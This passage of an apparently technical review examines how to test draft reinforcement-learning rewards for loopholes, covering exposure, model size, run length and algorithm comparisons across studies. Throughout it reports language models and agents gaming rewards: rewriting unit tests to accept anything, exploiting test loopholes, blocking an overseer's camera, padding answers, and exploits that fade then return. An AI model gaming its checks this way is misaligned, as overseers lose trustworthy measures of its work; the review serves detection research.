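Llama 3.1 8B saw the same examples but never learned the exploit, so the share of exploits in the data doesn't alone determine whether a model learns it. To test the effect of the share, Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. All three models started exploiting latest when the share was 5%. One reached an exploitation rate of about 80% at every share, while another levelled off at 19% when the share was 5% and at about 50% when it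 was higher. Khalifa and colleagues don't mention repeating the runs with different seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The examples may also influence which loophole a model uses. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test to accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to exploit without any examples, changed the target number to one it could reach. The examples may not be the only reason for this difference, since the models are also different. A team that tested only one of the models would have found only one of the two flaws.

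### How far the account extends

All the exposure results come from one small policy, trained with GRPO for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The cut-off of 1.92 probably doesn't carry over to other settings. In another experiment, Prime Intellect asked its model for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded the word "Tuesday", which appeared in 0.16% of responses before training. With 128 responses per step, that is an exposure of about 0.2. By step 100, the word was in 48% of responses, and the company concludes that no level of rarity is safe. Its learning rate was a hundred times that of Lyu and colleagues, though, so each reward may have changed the policy much more.

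Other features of the training setup also matter. In one *SimHack* example, the policy with the higher initial exploit rate took longer to reach the point where half of its answers were exploits. Training on easy problems first made this point come earlier than many other orderings did, perhaps because hard problems then came late, when few correct answers were left to compete with the exploits. *SimHack* also fits a simulator to ten runs of a small model and uses it to forecast the median onset for a larger one. Across eight configurations, the average error was 11%, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs. The simulator has to be fitted to runs in which the exploit has already appeared, so it can predict when a known exploit will take hold but can't reveal a new one.

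An exploit may also spread because it tends to accompany good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a language-model judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or certain words. They ran eight combinations of bias and task. In six, the policy learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation generally started earlier when answers with the rewarded feature were also more likely to succeed at the task. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited the bias in the other two because it produced the rewarded feature too rarely.

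*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a mathematical reason why both factors could matter. In a simplified model of training, two effects determine whether exploits make up a growing share of accepted answers. First, the pull towards exploits gets stronger as their share rises, so growth can lead to more growth. Second, learning to give correct answers can make exploits more or less likely, depending on how much the two have in common. Exposure doesn't measure either effect, which may be why it predicts the first exploit better than later ones.

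Very rare exploits are hard to measure in advance. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 sampled answers, its production rate is probably below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to 0.19 in the setup of Lyu and colleagues, about where "Tuesday" started. EleutherAI tried to estimate lower rates by giving a model the opening words of exploit-related reasoning and correcting for how unlikely the model was to write them itself. Early in training, the estimates were about 300 to 100,000 times too low, because most early exploits came from reasoning that didn't mention exploits.

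Designers can calculate exposure only for patterns they have already thought of. In the boiler room, they could count how often the starting policy covers the sensor, but only if they knew that covering it was a problem.

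## How long and how capable each run must be

A run with no exploits is weak evidence that a draft reward has no loopholes if the learner couldn't have used one, or if training stopped before it learned to. Suppose the boiler-room robot has to open a latch before it can cover the sensor. After a short run, it may have learned neither to open the latch nor to reach the boiler. Its episodes would then include no covered sensors but also hardly any inspections, so they wouldn't show which behaviour it would have learned with more training.

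A moderately weak learner can mislead designers more than a very weak one, because it may do the intended job fairly well. The designers then approve a reward that a stronger learner would exploit.

### Thresholds in network size

Pan and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this problem in four environments that simulate road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes, and the game Riverraid. They trained networks of different widths and depths. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. With five of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size, usually because the policy had switched to a different kind of behaviour.

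In the clearest example, the policy controls cars trying to merge onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the draft reward measures average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The average speed rose because the cars on the highway, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. The average commute got much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck. Designers who tested this reward only with small networks would have seen sensible merging.

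A policy's capability depends on how finely it can act and how good its information is, as well as on its size. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the draft reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulator, more random testing, which gives the policy better information, also lowered the true reward slightly. A crude simulator can therefore keep even a large network from finding a loophole. If the boiler-room simulator rounds the robot's arm movements to the nearest ten centimetres, the robot may never grip the latch.

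The Riverraid bug that kept the plane from moving fits this pattern less neatly, because Pan and colleagues don't link it to any particular network size.

### How firm the thresholds are

In describing their evaluation, Pan and colleagues don't say how many seeds they used for each network size. They also published 10 to 23 trained policies for each of five flawed rewards. For the speed reward in the merging task, they labelled 7 of 23 policies as problematic. Even 23 policies leave only a few for each network size. The true scores are averages over 5 episodes in the traffic tasks and 32 in the COVID simulator, but these episodes are not extra training runs.

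With one run per size, an apparent size threshold can arise by chance. If there were six sizes and every run had a 50% chance of learning the exploit, whatever its size, then in 5 of the 64 possible outcomes (8%) the smaller networks would all avoid the exploit and the larger ones would all learn it. Four such splits among nine rewards would be very unlikely by chance, so size probably did matter, but the exact position of each threshold is much less certain.

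Later papers have reproduced the exploits but not the thresholds. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) used the same traffic, COVID and glucose simulators and found that training on the draft rewards still led to exploitation. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, saw cars block the ramp again. Both papers used a single network design for each simulator. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also reversed the glucose task, using treatment cost as the draft reward and health risk as the true one, so their glucose result is a new example rather than a replication.

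Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a threshold in language models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on programming problems, with a test program containing three known loopholes. With the same training budget, the share of answers that were exploits reached 8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 48% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 65% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families all ended between 45% and 50%.

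Three sizes are too few to show how sudden the change is. The 7-billion figure also appears to come from a base model and the 14-billion figure from an instruction-tuned one, which could explain part of the gap. Because every model had the same training budget, the smallest may have needed more training.

### When a run is too short to fail

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* is an example of a clean result from very short runs. An agent on a four-by-four grid has to put a ball in a box while a camera watches, and it can score twice by blocking the camera first. MONA is a training method meant to prevent this. The agent plans only a few moves ahead, and an overseer who considers the longer term supplies the reward. In data released with the original study, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with an exploitation rate of 91.5%, while MONA with an exact overseer had a rate of zero.

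The extension replaced the exact overseer with learned ones, which make mistakes, and trained for 768 to 3,072 PPO steps, whereas the original runs lasted about a million. No configuration with a learned overseer returned to strong exploitation, and the best one showed none. But that agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the exact overseer, so the author's warning about agents that fail at everything applies to it.

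If a PPO step is one move on the board, as is usual, 3,072 steps cover only 61 full-length episodes, while a million cover 20,000. Most of the short configurations also had just one seed. The result could mean that MONA works with a learned overseer, or that no method would have produced an exploit in so few steps. Running ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps would help distinguish these explanations. If it didn't learn to block the camera either, the short runs wouldn't test MONA. The 91.5% figure comes from the long runs, so it can't serve as that comparison.

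### Checking a smaller budget

Short runs can be good enough if someone checks them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to train a new policy after every change to a reward, so they cut the amount of PPO training. They then confirmed that training on the flawed reward still consistently produced the exploit, and that training on the true reward still reached the best achievable score or came within one standard deviation of it.

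The table compares their budgets with those in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which uses the same four kinds of environment. Each budget is the batch size multiplied by the number of training iterations.

| Environment | Budget in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Budget in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* | Smaller budget as a share of the larger |
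|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | 3,840 × 100 = 384,000 | 3,860 × 260 = 1.0 million | 38% |
| Glucose | 10,000 × 150 = 1.5 million | 100,000 × 500 = 50 million | 3% |
| Traffic | 80,000 × 100 = 8 million | 40,000 × 250 = 10 million | 80% |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 | 3,000 × 500 = 1.5 million | 7% |

The exploits therefore still appeared in some environments after large cuts in training steps. But the step budgets that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues settled on differ by a factor of 80, so no single number of steps is enough for every reward.

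Designers with a new draft can repeat the check on the true reward by training a separate policy on their measure of intent. If that policy doesn't learn the job, the runs are too short or the learner is too weak. The check for exploits is harder to repeat because it requires a known exploit. Designers could plant a loophole and see whether the trained policies exploit it, but if it is easy to find, the runs will look more adequate than they are.

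Starting from a competent policy doesn't always make a test stronger. In the gridworld, the agent can visit a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw no exploitation when they started from a policy that already watered some of the tomatoes, so they started from random weights instead. In the other three environments, the exploits appeared even though training began from a reasonable policy.

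They also trained new policies on their repaired rewards for longer than they had trained during the repairs. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and COVID environments, but eventually got worse in the glucose environment. They advise training on a repaired reward for about as long as the runs used to repair it. By the same reasoning, test runs of 100 iterations that find no loopholes are poor evidence that a later run of 1,000 won't find any.

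### Exploits that arrive late or come back

In the main experiment by Beigi and colleagues, with the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of solutions that passed the flawed tests rose to 86%. The share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%. Sustained exploitation, defined as exploits in at least 25% of answers in two consecutive evaluations, began only around step 164, so designers who stopped at step 100 would have missed it.

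Exploitation can also fade and return. In some runs in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Golechha et al., 2026), models exploited the reward, then solved problems honestly for a while, and later went back to exploiting. The researchers attribute the return to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still returned to exploiting. The researchers then limited how many correct answers per step could influence training, from 50 down to 10. Lower limits shortened the honest phase in both models. Designers could use a similar limit to make a test less likely to end during this phase.

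The order of the training problems also affects when an exploit appears. *SimHack* used its simulator to choose four orderings that it predicted would delay a known exploit. In real runs, the exploit came to dominate 97% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. A run long enough to show an exploit under one ordering can therefore be too short under another.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

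If a run has the same small chance *h* of discovering an exploit at every training step, and discovery is enough to expose it, then *n* runs of *L* steps all miss it with probability

(1 − h)^(nL)

Only the total number of steps, nL, matters. With h = 0.001 and 3,000 steps in total, the chance of success is 95% whether the steps are split into sixty runs of 50, ten runs of 300, or a single run of 3,000.

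This changes if an exploit becomes visible only after a delay, say 100 steps after the policy first finds it. A discovery in the last 100 steps of a run then comes too late, so a run of L steps has only L − 100 useful steps. Sixty runs of 50 steps would find nothing, and adding more runs of that length would not help. Ten runs of 300 steps have 2,000 useful steps in total, which gives a success rate of 86%.

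By this reasoning, a single very long run would be best, but some runs may settle into a habit early on and never try the exploit. The last column of the table assumes that half of all runs do this.

| Plan for 3,000 steps | No delay | 100-step delay | 100-step delay, half of runs never try the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 runs of 50 steps | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 runs of 200 steps | 95% | 78% | 52% |
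| 10 runs of 300 steps | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 5 runs of 600 steps | 95% | 92% | 67% |
| 1 run of 3,000 steps | 95% | 95% | 47% |

With both complications included, a few runs, each several times longer than the delay, work best. The exact optimum depends on invented numbers, but the zeros in the top row don't depend on *h*. Delays in real training are also long enough to matter. If the 14-billion-parameter model always behaved as it did on average, twenty runs of 100 steps would show no sustained exploitation, while ten runs of 200 steps would all show it.

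Designers rarely know in advance how long hacking will take to appear, and the amount of experience in a training step varies. Lyu and colleagues found it more useful to count rewarded responses than steps. Sampling more answers per problem can also make hacking appear in fewer steps, as *SimHack* found with groups of 32 and 64 answers instead of 16, though each step then takes more computation.

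### Shortening the wait

Designers can sometimes save time by starting from a policy that has already learned to exploit an earlier draft. Beigi and colleagues took a policy at about step 180, when 40% of its answers were exploits, and trained it on the true reward for 80 steps. Exploits fell to 3%. When they brought back the flawed reward, sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. In other branches they closed two of the three loopholes, and within 60 steps the policy was exploiting the third in about half or more of its answers. Such a policy may quickly show whether a repair has left a similar loophole open. But it may be no better than a fresh policy at finding an unrelated loophole, because it has learned particular tricks.

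Asking the model about known exploits can also give early warning that it will start using them. Beigi and colleagues showed each saved version of the model a fixed set of known exploits and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. Among versions that still exploited in fewer than 5% of their own answers, those that did best on the questions were exploiting in 37% of answers 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that did worst. If a clean run scores highly on the questions, it would be sensible to let it continue. Like exposure, the method depends on exploits that the designers already know about.

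### Small models as stand-ins

*SimHack* gives the best support for running the whole search on small models, which take less compute to train. After learning from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, its simulator ranked eight configurations of a 4-billion-parameter model by when exploitation began, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual order. Both models could use the loophole, so the experiment shows only that a small model can help predict when a large one will exploit a loophole that both are known to be able to exploit.

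A sudden change in *p* with model size removes that assurance. If *p* is zero below some size, even a hundred clean runs of a small model don't bound *p* for the large one. A trend across several small models doesn't help either, since it may be flat until the threshold. Beigi and colleagues' questions would have given little warning across sizes, because the smallest model also did badly on them.

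Larger models don't always exploit more. *SpecBench* (2026) compared finished coding agents on tests they could see and tests they couldn't. Nearly all did well on the visible tests. Scores dropped on the hidden tests even for the strongest agents, but they dropped less for stronger agents than for weaker ones. Part of this difference may come from weaker agents writing fragile programs rather than exploiting the tests. In *Countdown-Code*, too, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to exploit the task without any examples, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not.

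If a small model finds an exploit, the reward has a loophole, whether or not a larger model would use it. Small runs are therefore a good way to find the easy loopholes first, but the test also needs some runs with the largest model the designers intend to train.

Suppose a reward has a loophole, and there is a 40% chance that only the large model can use it. Even an unlimited number of small runs would miss the loophole 40% of the time. Adding two large runs, each with a 30% chance of finding a loophole that only the large model can use, would reduce the chance of missing it to about 20%.

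## Cases and experiments that compare algorithms

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete levels while avoiding enemies. One policy that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained with evolution strategies (ES) completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms start to blink and the score climbs to nearly a million, but the game doesn't advance to the next level. The researchers could not explain why this happens.

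They compared the older form of ES, which keeps only the best-scoring perturbations, with their own implementation of the version by Salimans and colleagues. They ran each form three times on this game. The table gives each final policy's average score over 30 evaluations.

| Form of ES | Highest run | Middle run | Lowest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older form | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| Version by Salimans and colleagues | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

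One exploiting run in three gives a 95% interval for *p* from 1% to 91%. Three clean runs of the other form are compatible with any *p* up to 71%. If both forms were equally likely to find the bug and only one of the six runs found it, that run would be of the older form half the time.

Even one in three may be too high. Before the main comparison, Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried six settings for the number of perturbations that the older form keeps, with three runs each, and chose one. They don't say how many of those 18 runs found the bug. If only one did, the interval is 0.1% to 27%.

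Training length mattered too, because a test that stopped after about a fifth of the training time would have missed the bug. The researchers also saved each policy at that point, and the three policies of the older form scored 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850. Each got exactly the same score in all 30 evaluations.

The final policy triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 evaluations, which differed in how many idle moves came before the policy took control. A tester would therefore have had a 27% chance of seeing the bug by replaying one episode, 46% with two and 96% with ten. Here the average score alone would have raised suspicion, but an exploit with a more ordinary score could easily go unseen in a few replays.

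The older form also found a second trick in Q\*bert. The agent waits until an enemy is next to it, then jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but the points for killing the enemy earn an extra life, so it repeats the cycle and never finishes the level.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained only ES on these games, so their results don't show whether ES is unusually good at finding loopholes. They also used the raw game scores. Other researchers sometimes clip rewards, which makes a large bonus worth no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think their Space Invaders agent concentrated on the mother ship, a target that appears only occasionally, because the scores weren't clipped. Clipping changes the draft reward, so if an ES run with raw scores finds an exploit and a PPO run with clipped scores doesn't, the reason may be the clipping rather than the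 algorithm.

In two other games, ES mostly got stuck. In most Seaquest runs, the agent learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until the oxygen ran out. Those runs would reveal little about loopholes that can only be reached in a longer game.

### What anecdotes leave out

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such surprises. Programs in digital evolution, the wider family that includes ES, copy candidate solutions, vary them at random and favour the ones that do well. The organisers wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32.

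Two of the four groups of anecdotes concern loopholes. In one, the scoring rule rewards something other than what the researcher wanted, as when the Q\*bert agent farms extra lives. In the other, evolution exploits a bug that nobody knew about, as with the blinking platforms.

A single well-documented case, such as the Q\*bert bug, proves that a loophole exists and that the algorithm can reach it, but it doesn't show how often the algorithm would find the loophole again. Most of these surprises are never published, because researchers tend to treat them as obstacles, fix the bug and carry on with the experiment. Uneventful runs are even less likely to be reported. The 90 submissions might come from a thousand experiments, a rate of 9%, or from a hundred thousand, a rate of 0.09%.

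The collection isn't a basis for ranking algorithms either, because the organisers asked only researchers who work on evolution. Reinforcement learning also finds game bugs, as the stationary plane in Riverraid showed.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Designers usually choose a reward by trying several and keeping the one that works best with their algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experienced practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward, and 92% said by trial and error. The researchers then tested whether a reward that works well with one learner also works well with another.

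The test environment is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

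Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of every action in every state. They ranked the rewards by how much time the agents spent not hungry during training, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. They also ranked 107 rewards under four algorithms: PPO, Q-learning, DDQN (a version of Q-learning with neural networks) and A2C (which is similar to PPO but has no clip). They averaged each result over ten agents.

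To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. The last column converts it into the share of pairs of rewards that both rankings put in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Learners compared | Rewards | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
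| Q-learning, discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Q-learning, discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Q-learning, learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

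In most rows, a reward that works better than another with one learner has barely more than a 50% chance of working better with the other learner. Changing only the discount factor or the learning rate has about as large an effect as changing the algorithm. Reward rankings agree most between PPO and A2C, which have the most similar update rules.

Some of this disagreement may be noise, because averages of ten agents still vary. Ranking the rewards twice with the same algorithm would show how much. Booth and colleagues retested one of the most extreme cases, a reward that had scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap had nearly halved, as expected when a result is picked for being extreme, but it was still large and statistically significant.

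The team then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, design a reward for the same task. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the best agents. On average, they tried about four different rewards.

Booth and colleagues counted a participant's final reward as overfitted if a reward the participant had tried and dropped did much better with a standard version of PPO, A2C or DDQN. This was true of 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final reward encoded the task at least in the easier layouts. One of them dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. The figure of 15 in 22 needs some caution because the definition is generous. A typical participant had tried three other rewards, so with three algorithms the final choice could lose in any of nine comparisons.

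### A loophole that depends on the layout

The same study found outright loopholes in 16 of the 30 final rewards (53%), whose optimal policies failed to do the task when the food and water were in opposite corners. Only five rewards failed in the easier layouts, where the food and water were in neighbouring corners.

One participant's reward gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and −0.05 for being both. An agent can earn about 0.5 per step by staying at the water and never eating. If the food is three steps away, going back and forth earns roughly 0.6 per step, so the best policy does the task. If the food is nine steps away, going back and forth earns only about 0.4 per step, because the agent spends much of its time walking and often becomes thirsty on the way. The best policy is then to stay at the water.

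The layout changed at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, and four of the twelve possible layouts had the food and water in opposite corners. Whatever the algorithm, a designer who tried this reward once would have missed these harder layouts two-thirds of the time, and one who tried it three times would have missed them 30% of the time. For finding a loophole like this one, testing more layouts would help more than trying another algorithm.

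Most participants chose their numbers by judging how good each situation was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, which is why the agent can collect more reward by staying at the water. Booth and colleagues consider judging each situation in itself the main cause of the invalid rewards.

### Why the design algorithm makes a weak test

Booth and colleagues' experiments measure how well agents do the task, not how often they find exploits. But designing a reward by trial and error also affects which loopholes remain. If designers use PPO to develop a reward, they notice and repair the exploits it finds. The loopholes left are mostly ones that PPO seldom finds, so more PPO runs are unlikely to reveal them.

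Suppose the boiler-room reward has a 50% chance of containing each of two loopholes. For each loophole, the table gives the chance that an agent learns to exploit it in one training run if it exists.

| Loophole | One PPO run | One run of another algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for PPO | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Hard for PPO | 0.02 | 0.30 |

During design, five PPO runs on the final draft find no exploit. This lowers the chance that the first loophole is present from 50% to 3%, but the chance for the second falls only to 47%. Five more PPO runs would have a 7% chance of finding an exploit, while five runs of the other algorithm would have a 40% chance. The other algorithm does better here because the designers have not already used it to filter the reward. It isn't better at finding loopholes in general, since it is five times worse than PPO at finding the first one.

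The same argument applies to an algorithm's settings. If the designers always used a discount factor of 0.99, a run with a different discount factor may be a more useful test than a run with a different seed.

When an agent does badly with the new algorithm, the designers have to check whether it has learned an exploit or the reward is just hard to learn from with that algorithm. Booth and colleagues suggest specifying two rewards, one that defines the task and another that makes it easier to learn. In a loophole search, the first reward is the natural measure of whether an agent does what the designers intended, but it can also be wrong, so it needs its own test.

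### Five algorithms in fifteen environments

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) has the broadest comparison, covering 15 environments and five algorithms: PPO, SAC, DQN, Rainbow (an extension of DQN) and A3C (a version of A2C in which several copies of the agent learn in parallel). It used ten seeds per configuration. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that the agent was exploiting the reward in 21.3% of them. The rate ranged from 17.8% for SAC to 26.4% for A3C.

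Those two rates may reflect the environments as much as the algorithms. The five Atari games have a fixed set of actions, such as joystick moves, which DQN and Rainbow require. The four simulated robots have continuous actions, such as joint forces, which SAC in its usual form requires. Across all algorithms, experts found exploitation in 28.7% of Atari episodes and 16.2% of robot episodes, a larger gap than between A3C and SAC.

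The environments could even account for the whole difference. Suppose the algorithm had no effect, and 82% of the A3C episodes came from Atari and 18% from the robots. The expected rate for A3C would be

0.82 × 28.7% + 0.18 × 16.2% = 26.4%

If 13% of the SAC episodes came from Atari, SAC's expected rate would be 17.8%. Both figures match the reported ones. This is only an illustration, and Shihab and colleagues describe Atari rates as high across algorithms, which suggests that several algorithms ran on the same games. But their text doesn't give separate rates for A3C and SAC in the same environment, which a fair comparison needs.

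The rates are also per episode, while *p* is per run, which affects how much evidence the study contains. If the experts' episodes were spread evenly over all 750 planned runs, each algorithm would have about 431 labelled episodes from 150 runs. If those episodes were independent, the difference of 8.6 percentage points would be about three times its standard error. If the episodes within a run were all alike, each algorithm would have only 150 independent observations, and the difference would be 1.8 times its standard error, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

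Shihab and colleagues also use a broad definition of exploitation. Nearly a fifth of the cases fall into a category that includes agents taking inefficient paths, and those agents may just have learned badly. An algorithm that learns slowly in a given environment could therefore have a high rate of exploitation without finding any loophole.

They attribute the ranking to A3C's aggressive exploration and SAC's conservative policy updates. They did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with SAC's objective, which rewards the policy for acting randomly. In a separate experiment on custom environments, they varied the reward instead of the algorithm. Matching the reward more closely to the true goal lowered the exploitation rate by about 31 percentage points, more than three times the gap between A3C and SAC.

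PPO had the largest share of exploits that appeared and then disappeared during training, 14% compared with an average of 9%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, testing checkpoints saved during training is particularly useful for PPO runs.

### A ranking that reverses between language models

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared algorithms on the same task, which removes the main doubt about the study by Shihab and colleagues. They trained four language models to give helpful answers, using a reward model trained on human preferences. A separate language model judged how often the trained models' answers were better than those of the starting policy. They counted it as exploitation if the reward kept rising while this win rate fell.

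The exploits included long responses that did not answer the question. When a user asked how the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas compare, one policy generated long praise of the Caribbean's beaches and hotels but no comparison.

The table shows what happened with the unmodified reward. The numbers are training examples.

| Starting model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Exploitation after about 10,000 | Exploitation from about 15,000, then collapse | Mostly stable |
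| Gemma2-9B | Exploitation from 1,500, then collapse | Signs of exploitation by 3,000, then collapse | Mild exploitation from 3,400 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Exploitation from 1,600, then collapse | No clear exploitation | Sustained exploitation from 1,700 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | No clear exploitation | No sustained exploitation | No sustained exploitation |

With the two Gemma models, A2C seems better at finding loopholes. With Llama3.1-8B, A2C shows no clear sign of an exploit, while GRPO's win rate falls from about 0.68 to 0.52 as its reward rises. With Qwen3-4B-Base, none of the three algorithms finds a lasting exploit. Designers who tested this kind of reward only with A2C on Llama3.1-8B, or only on Qwen3-4B-Base, would have seen no clear warning.

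The Gemma2-2B row is not a fair comparison, however. Fu and colleagues trained PPO and A2C on half of the roughly 43,000 examples but GRPO on only a fifth, or about 8,600. GRPO therefore stopped training before the point where PPO or A2C began to exploit the reward. For the other three models, all the algorithms trained on the same number of examples.

Learning rates may also explain part of the reversal. GRPO's learning rate was twice A2C's on Gemma2-9B but 20 times A2C's on Llama3.1-8B, where GRPO exploited the reward and A2C did not. A high learning rate isn't enough by itself to cause exploitation, since GRPO remained stable on Qwen3-4B-Base with a learning rate 40 times A2C's.

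Fu and colleagues don't say how many seeds they used. If each entry in the table comes from one run, the reversal could also be luck. Suppose A2C and GRPO each had a 50% chance of sustained exploitation on Gemma2-9B and, independently, on Llama3.1-8B. There would be a one-in-eight chance that one algorithm exploited the reward only on Gemma2-9B and the other only on Llama3.1-8B.

Several runs collapsed. Their reward eventually fell along with the win rate, so the policy was no longer exploiting anything. Fu and colleagues trace this kind of instability to the network that predicts rewards, which PPO and A2C use but GRPO doesn't. The final policy of such a run produces low-scoring nonsense, so testers might dismiss the whole run as a failure.

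### GRPO and evolution strategies on a reward for short answers

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared GRPO and ES on a reward with an obvious loophole. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly, with the reward

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

The reward never checks whether the answer is correct. If the shortest correct answer is "Red", any three characters earn full marks. Training used only two questions, with the answers "8" and "No", so any one character for the first and any two for the second were enough for a perfect score.

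Each setting had four seeds and 1,000 training iterations. GRPO sometimes learned to output short strings of meaningless symbols when it had no KL penalty or a very weak one, but not when the penalty was stronger. ES had no KL penalty and its average reward was about as high, but none of its runs learned the exploit.

| Algorithm | KL penalty weight | Runs | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 4 | Sometimes |
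| GRPO | 0.01 | 4 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 4 | None reported |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 4 | None reported |
| ES, two noise settings | None | 8 | None |

Eight clean ES runs are consistent with a *p* of up to 37%, even if both noise settings had the same *p*. Qiu and colleagues don't give the number of exploiting GRPO runs, but their averages for the first two rows exclude the exploiting models and have standard deviations. If those averages cover whole runs, each row must have at least two clean runs, so one or two of the four runs in each row exploited the reward, or two to four out of eight in total. If the algorithm made no difference, all the exploiting runs would be GRPO runs 23% of the time if there were two, and 4% of the time if there were four. The result suggests that the algorithm makes a difference, but the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the missing count.

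Different seeds of the same configuration gave different results here and in Q\*bert, but not in the earlier language-model experiments with exact counts. "Sometimes" means that a single GRPO run could have given either result.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES avoids the exploit because averaging over perturbed models penalises narrow exploits, as the update rule implies. But they did not measure how easily perturbations disrupt this exploit. One could test this directly by adding ES-sized noise to a GRPO model that gives meaningless symbols and seeing whether it still gives them. If it does, something else must explain the difference, perhaps how the two methods generate answers. GRPO samples each token at random, which gives it many chances to produce an odd symbol, whereas each perturbed ES model in this experiment always chose its most likely token.

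GRPO's results also depended on its settings. At two lower learning rates, its answers scored about the same as the starting model's. Those runs had hardly learned to be brief, so a tester could learn nothing about loopholes from the absence of an exploit. GRPO came close to the maximum reward only at the highest learning rate with little or no penalty, and the exploit appeared there too. Qiu and colleagues reasonably count this against GRPO for training a useful model, but a tester looking for loopholes would want those settings.

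### Replies about forgetting

Qiu and colleagues found that ES did better than GRPO on Countdown, the task of combining numbers to reach a target. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same ES code but a different implementation of GRPO, and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight combinations of model and task, usually by a few percentage points.

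Differences between implementations of GRPO may explain much of this disagreement. In a later version of their paper, Qiu and colleagues tested two implementations on Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. One reached about 14% accuracy and the other 27.8%, while ES reached 37.3%. Abdi and colleagues got 56.4% with GRPO and 53.0% with ES on the same model and task. If two implementations of the same algorithm can differ twofold in accuracy, they may also differ in how often they find exploits.

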